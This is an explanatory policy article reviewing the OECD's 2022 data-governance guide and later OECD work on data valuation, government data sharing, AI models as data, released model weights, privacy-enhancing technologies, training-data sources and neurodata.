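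Shared standards make it easier for customers to leave a company, which helps competition. But a company that expects to lose customers may invest less in its data, and a very detailed standard may be too expensive for small firms to follow. A rule meant to weaken a dominant company could therefore protect it.

Data can also strengthen a dominant firm without any help from regulation. The OECD companion report describes a cycle in which data improve a product, the better product attracts more use, and that use generates more data. To judge whether data actually give a firm market power, the guide suggests questions along these lines:

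- Exactly which data matter in this market?
- Could a rival compete without them, or buy a substitute?
- Is one fixed data set enough, or does the firm need a constant flow?
- How accurate are the data?
- Are they useful in small amounts, or only at scale?
- Do they require other data, skills or equipment to be useful?

Scale matters when choosing a remedy. A single search query is worth very little to a search engine, which needs enormous numbers of them to improve, but one person's data can be valuable to a social network. Letting users transfer their own data would therefore probably help a new social network more than a new search engine.

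### Three ways to value data

Governments would find it easier to decide how much to invest in data if they knew what data were worth. The OECD guide compares three methods:

- The market-based approach uses the price of comparable data. Most data are never sold, so this captures only a small part of their value. Direct sales of data in the United States came to an estimated $33.3 billion in 2019.
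- The net present value approach estimates the future income from the data. It could be accurate in theory, but statisticians can't easily predict the income from data that many people may use in ways nobody has thought of yet.
- The sum-of-cost approach adds up what it cost to produce the data.

The guide describes the sum-of-cost approach as the most promising for data that a firm produces for its own use. Such data have no market price, but Statistics Canada estimated the costs of producing them from wages and employment. National accounts already use this approach for software and research that firms produce for themselves.

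However, cost is a weak measure of usefulness. A €2 million database adds the same amount to the national total whether it is worthless or saves lives. The guide acknowledges that none of the three methods captures the wider social value of data or the harm from their misuse. The sum-of-cost approach can therefore show how much a country invests in data, but not whether it should invest more.

### How reliable are the estimated benefits?

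According to the guide, opening data can create 10 to 20 times as much value for users as for the data holder, and 20 to 50 times as much for the wider economy. The total gains are 0.1% to 1.5% of GDP for public-sector data, and 1% to 2.5% when private-sector data are included.

These figures come from the OECD's 2019 study, which collected them from earlier research. The study's chapter *Economic and social benefits of data access and sharing* describes the results as "a rough estimate" of relative effects and warns that the overall benefits are difficult to quantify. The OECD's summary also mentions that a few studies found gains of up to 4% of GDP, a figure the guide leaves out. According to the summary, the size of the effect depends on which data the researchers included and how open they assumed the data to be.

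The multipliers imply that data holders receive very little of the total benefit, between about 1.4% and 3.2% if the three groups don't overlap. This supports the guide's concern about incentives, but the exact shares shouldn't be given much weight because some holders may earn less from open data, and a multiple of a loss can't measure a benefit.

It is also unclear whether the GDP figures describe gains that countries already have or could have. In the 2019 summary, data sharing "is estimated to generate" these benefits. The OECD's *Data governance*, an undated web page that repeats the range of 1% to 2.5%, instead describes a potential that countries have not reached. The difference matters to a finance ministry deciding whether to pay for a new data programme.

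The Open Data Institute's *Understanding the social and economic value of sharing data* (2023) similarly notes "multiple issues" in estimating the value of shared data. The estimates seem good enough to support the claim that much of the benefit goes to people other than the data holder. But they can't show that a particular policy is worth its cost, and the guide does not present them as net of collection costs or harm from misuse.

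### What governments do in practice

The OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026) describes more recent practice inside government. It draws on surveys of 36 OECD countries, excluding Germany and the United States, about policies in force in 2023 and 2024. Its figures do not measure the guide's effect, because the surveys were not designed to separate the guide's influence from other causes, such as EU open data law. The surveys also provide little information about private companies.

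The OECD's *Strengthening digital public infrastructure and data governance* (2026), a chapter of the Outlook, reports that 34 of the 36 countries had a data strategy for the public sector, but 62% had ways to monitor its results. The chapter also reports that overlapping rules on privacy, security and competition can still hinder data sharing. Some agencies also have a reason to resist integration, since they may lose part of their role. The Outlook's opening chapter, *Digital governments at a turning point* (2026), concludes that governments have many individual initiatives but lack "institutional coherence", which is much the same problem the guide set out to address in 2022.

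Thirty of the 36 countries had a national system through which public bodies can exchange data. How much these bodies use it is less clear. The Outlook's executive summary gives 63% as the average share of public institutions that share data through their national system, but its detailed chapter gives 63% as the share of countries, 23 out of 36, where more than half of central government institutions use the system. The country count is probably safer, since the chapter explains how it was reached.

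On average, 57% of the data sets that the OECD considers especially valuable were openly available, up from 47% in the previous edition. The gaps are largest for data that might embarrass companies or officials. Only 9% of countries published company ownership information as open data, and the same share published senior officials' declarations of interests. Only 11 of 35 countries had evaluated the economic impact of their open data, which helps explain why the OECD still relies on rough estimates.

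Across 30 OECD countries, only 52% of people trust their government to use their personal data for legitimate purposes alone. This figure appears to come from an OECD survey carried out in late 2023, with nearly 60,000 responses (OECD, 2024). *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (OECD, 2026) describes the next round, which covered 33 OECD countries, and Chronicle.lu reports that the average was again 52%. The two rounds covered different sets of countries, so they are not strictly comparable, but they show no sign of growing confidence in how governments handle people's data.

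## What later OECD work on AI and data took from the guide

The OECD guide discusses AI mainly as a reason why older data safeguards, such as broad consent, purpose limits and anonymisation, have become weaker. It also treats AI as something firms could use more, and lists legal uncertainty, caused by the many overlapping laws on data, as a possible reason why few use it.

The committee approved the guide about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and so before the wide use of generative AI (systems that produce new text, images or sound in response to a prompt). Later OECD papers had to address where developers may get their training data and who may have the trained model, two questions that generative AI made urgent. These papers share many ideas with the guide, but most also appear in the Privacy Guidelines, the Data-sharing Recommendation or the OECD's 2019 study. The clearest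 direct link is a single citation in a policy brief.

### The companion document and brief of 2025

In February 2025 the OECD published *Enhancing Access to and Sharing of Data in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a companion document to the Data-sharing Recommendation, and a short policy brief with the same main title. The companion document is separate from the companion report published with the guide in 2022. It explains how to apply the Recommendation and collects examples of national policy. Some of the examples show when governments have regulated access to data, a question the Recommendation leaves open.

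The OECD brief cites the guide in its passage on FAIR (findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable) data, to support the statement that governments are setting up platforms and repositories for public-sector, health and research data. The brief also recommends applying the FAIR principles to open-source AI models, although it acknowledges that repositories may not work as well for models as for data.

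Reimsbach-Kounatze, who co-wrote the guide, is also one of the brief's three contacts. Other similarities are harder to trace to the guide. For instance, the brief mentions countries that use their national statistical offices as trusted data intermediaries. The guide gives a detailed example from Australia, where the government planned to spend AUD 131 million between 2017 and 2020 on making better use of its data, and made its statistical office the first body accredited to link data from different agencies. But the Recommendation also promotes trusted third parties, so the idea could easily have come from there.

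### Are AI models data?

The brief mainly adds the argument that certain AI models are themselves data. The Recommendation defines data as "recorded information in structured or unstructured formats", and training encodes information from the training data into the model. The brief concludes that the openness rule (as open as possible, as closed as necessary) should apply to such models too. Otherwise a government might have careful rules for a hospital's scans but none for a model that retains details of them.

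This helps with the earlier hospital example, where it was unclear whether a trained model could leave the secure environment. If the model counts as data, the hospital can't treat it as a harmless by-product and has to decide who may use it, separately from its decision about the scans.

The argument is strongest for models that memorise. Suppose a hospital trains two models on the same 10,000 patient records. One is a three-number formula that predicts how long a patient will stay. The other is a language model that can reproduce a patient's letter when given the letter's first line. Both encode information from the records, but publishing the formula would reveal almost nothing about any patient. The brief applies its argument only to "certain" models and gives no test for which ones qualify. OECD's *Rethinking AI data*, a blog post from 2026, gives a narrower account of the 2025 work,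 including models when they have memorised training data. That would cover the language model and probably exclude the formula.

Another difficulty is that the brief lists algorithms and software among the resources people need to use data, which suggests that they are not data themselves. A trained model is both a record and a tool. A leaked customer list is harmful because of what it reveals, but a model that reveals nothing about its training data can still be harmful because of what it can do. The openness rule can cover this risk, since national security is an accepted reason for keeping something closed, but the guide's checklist has no question about what the shared item can do.

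A better argument for treating models and data alike seems to be that they have similar economic properties. Many people can use copies of a model at once, its developer can't easily stop others from re-using a copy, and a model is expensive to make but cheap to copy. Openness, control and investment therefore conflict in much the same way for models as for data, whether or not the definition of data includes models.

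Whether a model contains *personal* data is a separate question, and data protection authorities have differed on it. Hamburg's authority argued in July 2024 that large language models do not store personal data, although their outputs may include them. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, was more cautious in December 2024. It said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that authorities should judge case by case how likely it is that someone could extract the data. A model could therefore be data under the Recommendation but fall outside the Privacy Guidelines, so an official has to consider both questions.

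### Released weights and lost control

The guide warns that data holders lose control of data once it leaves their systems. Released model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, seem an especially clear case, though the guide doesn't use this example. A developer that keeps the weights and offers the model through a website can correct it, block a user or shut it down. Once the developer publishes the weights, other people can run copies on their own computers, where the developer can't do any of these things. A licence may prohibit certain uses, but to enforce it the developer has to find violators and go to court.

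Mistakes are also harder to fix in a model than in a table. A company that finds a patient's name in a spreadsheet can at least delete the row from its own copy. A model doesn't store the name in one row, so removing it reliably may require retraining, which doesn't change the copies others have already downloaded.

The OECD's *AI openness*, a primer for policy makers, also treats openness as a matter of degree. It says that "open source", a term from software, doesn't fully describe AI, since a developer may, for example, publish a model's weights but keep the training data secret. The primer also uses marginality, which means comparing a release with what people can already do without it. This would be a useful addition to the guide's risk-based approach, because a new model adds little risk if equally capable weights are already public. A weakness of judging each release this way is that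 many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

### Two versions of the openness continuum

The 2025 brief keeps the guide's openness continuum but redefines the first two levels. In the guide, Level 1 is access for a specific outside party, and Level 2 is sharing within a community, for example through conditioned access. In the brief, Level 1 is conditioned access, and Level 2 is access on terms that do not depend on who the user is, possibly for a fee. Level 3 is still open data.

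| Arrangement | Guide (2022) | Brief (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital keeps its scans to itself | Level 0 | Below Level 1 |
| A bank sends a customer's records to a budgeting service she chose | Level 1 | Level 1 |
| Twenty approved teams use scans in a secure environment | Level 2 | Level 1 |
| Anyone can buy a road map at the same price | Between Levels 2 and 3 | Level 2 |
| Anyone can download bus timetables free, for any purpose | Level 3 | Level 3 |

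The newer version follows the Recommendation's definitions more closely and avoids the guide's confusing use of "non-discriminatory" for sharing within a community. It also makes clear where data on sale to everyone belongs, which the guide's levels do not.

But the new Level 1 is very broad. It includes both cases in the hospital example, giving one company access and giving 20 teams access, even though their risks and benefits were very different. An official who uses the checklist with the newer scale therefore has to record who gets access, for what purpose and under which controls, because the level alone gives little information about them.

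Officials also need to state which version of the scale they are using. A health ministry that recorded its research platform as Level 2 in 2023 would have to record it as Level 1 on the newer scale, so its data would appear to have become less open even though nothing had changed.

The guide's levels can be applied to models with some care. Weights that anyone can download for free are not at Level 3 if the licence bans certain uses, because open data must be usable for any purpose. If a company sells access to a model through a website on the same terms to everyone, the service resembles Level 2, but the weights are at Level 0 because the company keeps them.

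### Strategies that leave out models

According to the brief, national data strategies have gradually begun to cover data for AI but rarely cover the sharing of AI models, which it calls a "critical policy gap". Single-sector strategies are the most common, particularly for public-sector and health data. Some countries have no national strategy but co-ordinate their policies through groups of ministries.

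How serious the gap is depends partly on whether models belong in a data strategy. A government could cover them in its AI strategy instead, where many people would look for them. The greater danger is that data officials and AI officials each assume the other group is handling models. The guide's question about co-operation between domestic agencies would help to expose this if someone asked it about models.

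### Sharing models without revealing them

The OECD's *Sharing trustworthy AI models with privacy-enhancing technologies* (2025) divides the uses of privacy-enhancing technologies into two types. In the first, developers improve a model while using as little input data as possible and keeping those data confidential. In the second, several parties build or share a model confidentially.

The tools for the second type include homomorphic encryption (which the guide also covers), differential privacy and trusted execution environments. Differential privacy adds carefully chosen noise during a calculation so that the result reveals little about any one person. Trusted execution environments are protected areas of a computer where code can run without the computer's operator seeing the contents.

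The second type differs from most of the guide's examples because each side may have information to keep from the other. Suppose a company wants to test its lung disease model on a hospital's scans. The hospital doesn't want the company to see the scans, and the company doesn't want the hospital to copy the model's weights. They could run the test in a trusted execution environment that shows both only the accuracy score.

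The OECD paper warns that the tools are "not silver bullets", and that balancing usefulness, efficiency and ease of use remains difficult even when developers combine them. The guide reaches a similar conclusion and adds that legal obligations are also necessary. This is weak evidence of influence, because the OECD also worked separately on these technologies, including in its 2023 report. The tools also have to be in place before a developer publishes a model's weights. Encryption and protected hardware don't help after that, although differential privacy during training would still limit what the weights reveal.

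### Matching privacy principles with AI principles

The OECD's *AI, data governance and privacy* (2024) is about a different gap, between privacy policymakers and AI policymakers. The OECD's AI Principles, adopted in 2019 and updated in 2024, are separate from its Privacy Guidelines and had 46 adherents at the time of the report. When the OECD reviewed the Privacy Guidelines in 2021, the adhering countries chose to deal with AI through guidance on the AI Principles, and experts warned that most such principles mention privacy only in general terms.

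The report compares the Privacy Guidelines with the five AI Principles that concern values, and finds that the two groups use some of the same words differently. Fairness and transparency are two examples:

| Term | In the Privacy Guidelines | In the AI Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Organisations collect data by lawful and fair means | AI systems respect human rights and do not discriminate |
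| Transparency | People can learn what data an organisation has about them and why | People can also understand how a system reached a result that affects them |

A bank that uses AI to decide on loans could satisfy one meaning of fairness and violate the other. It might collect every record honestly and with consent, and still train a model that rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. Or it might make the model's decisions fairer by secretly buying data on women's finances, which would be a less fair way to collect data.

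An organization can likewise be transparent about how it uses data but not about how it makes decisions, or the reverse. World Law Group's *Key Aspects of the New OECD Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) connects transparency to telling people how AI systems use their personal data. The bank could describe that use fully in a privacy notice and still be unable to explain why its model rejected a particular customer. It could also give her an accurate explanation, such as two missed payments, without mentioning that it bought the payment records from a broker.

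The OECD report concludes that developments in AI are "mainly compatible with" privacy rules and can even reinforce them. This conclusion seems more convincing for the principles than for current practice, because the report also finds that there has been little discussion of how to make scraping personal data (copying it automatically from websites) consistent with the Privacy Guidelines, or of how people can exercise their privacy rights when developers build generative AI.

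The paper criticises the two groups for working separately, much as the guide criticises siloed policy. However, the overview of OECD privacy work in the paper's introduction doesn't mention the guide. It names the Privacy Guidelines, the Data-sharing Recommendation, the declaration on government access and the 2023 report on privacy-enhancing technologies. The foundation that the paper and the guide share is therefore mostly the OECD's legal instruments.

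### Where training data come from

OECD's *Mapping relevant data collection mechanisms for AI training*, published in October 2025, classifies the ways in which developers get data. BABL AI's *OECD Maps Data Collection Mechanisms Driving AI Training* summarises the categories, which the table compares with the guide's four origins of data:

| Source | Mechanism | Example | Closest origin in the guide |
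|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals and organisations | They provide data | Text typed into a chatbot | Volunteered |
| | The service observes them | Metadata from online activity | Observed |
| | They donate data | Records for health research | Volunteered |
| Third parties | Commercial licence | OpenAI's agreement with The Associated Press | Acquired |
| | Open data | ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures | Acquired |
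| | Web scraping | Text for large language models | Acquired |

The first two mechanisms are close to the guide's volunteered and observed data, but the guide's distinction was already in the 2019 study. The newer classification is more useful for AI training because the guide's category of acquired data covers both a licence that a publisher negotiated and articles that a developer copied without asking, and the publisher's legal position is very different in each case. Derived data have no row because a company creates them instead of collecting them.

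The categories can overlap. BABL AI lists Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, as open data, but Common Crawl collects those pages by scraping. Developers can download the archive for free, even though the people who wrote the pages may never have agreed to their use in AI training. Labelling the archive as open doesn't settle whether every use of it is lawful.

The OECD's *From scraping to ethical sharing*, a 2026 report from the VIADUCT initiative, looks at how developers could move from scraping to agreed sharing. The report is associated with the Global Partnership on AI, an international group that works with the OECD, and draws on 25 interviews and two workshops held in 2025. Such evidence can show which obstacles people face, but not how common they are.

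According to the OECD blog post about the report, developers still lack usable, high-quality data, even though Common Crawl had more than 300 billion web pages in early 2026. Much of the best material is in private databases, and the holders worry about legal risk and confidentiality. Scraping has also led to more than 50 copyright and data protection lawsuits worldwide.

The VIADUCT report sorts data into five groups under EU law: copyrighted content, personal data, trade secrets, public-sector data and open data. These groups roughly subdivide the guide's personal, private and public domains. The guide's diagram has the advantage of showing overlaps, since one item can belong to several groups. The blog post gives social media posts as an example of copyrighted content, but many of them are also personal data, so a licence from the copyright holder may not be enough.

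For all five groups, the report recommends that sharing comply with the law, give both sides reasons for trust, and be fair to the organisations that supply the data, including through payment where appropriate. This call for fairness is close to the guide's concern with incentives. A newspaper that gets nothing from AI developers has a reason to block their software, and may have less money for the reporting they want to use.

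The report treats its main options, such as licences, opt-outs and tools that trace a model's output to its sources, as partial remedies. The VIADUCT work is presented as a complement to the Data-sharing Recommendation, so the ideas the two share more likely came from the Recommendation than from the guide.

### Data from the brain

In October 2026 the OECD published a paper on neurodata, meaning data about the brain and nervous system. According to LaCasse's *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues*, an OECD group of privacy officials and other digital experts wrote it with a second group, made up mainly of neurotechnology experts. The paper includes a study of 16 firms in six OECD countries.

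The firms generally distinguish between physiological data, non-physiological data, inferred data, and ancillary data such as metadata from a medical device. Inferred data, which could include an AI model's conclusion about someone's emotions, are similar to the guide's derived data and raise the same problem for consent.

The paper's approach also resembles the guide's. Christina Michelakaki, an OECD policy analyst, said that rules should depend on the context, purpose and risk of each use, and that governance becomes harder as data move between organisations. The recommendations include clearer responsibilities, common standards, secure sharing and better international co-operation, which all have counterparts in the guide's checklist. But these ideas are common in data policy, so they may not have come from the guide.

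The study also illustrates the problem the guide set out to solve. The firms reported contact with medical device regulators, but almost none reported contact with data protection authorities. A regulator that checks whether a headset is safe to wear may have no reason to ask what happens to the recordings.

Jared Genser, outside general counsel to the Neuro Rights Foundation, disagrees with leaving so much to context. He recommends treating neural data, and what companies infer from them, as sensitive from the start. This would protect people even when a company underestimates the risk, but it would burden harmless uses more than the OECD's approach would. A country could combine the two by giving all neural data basic protection and requiring more for riskier uses, such as employers monitoring their workers' attention.
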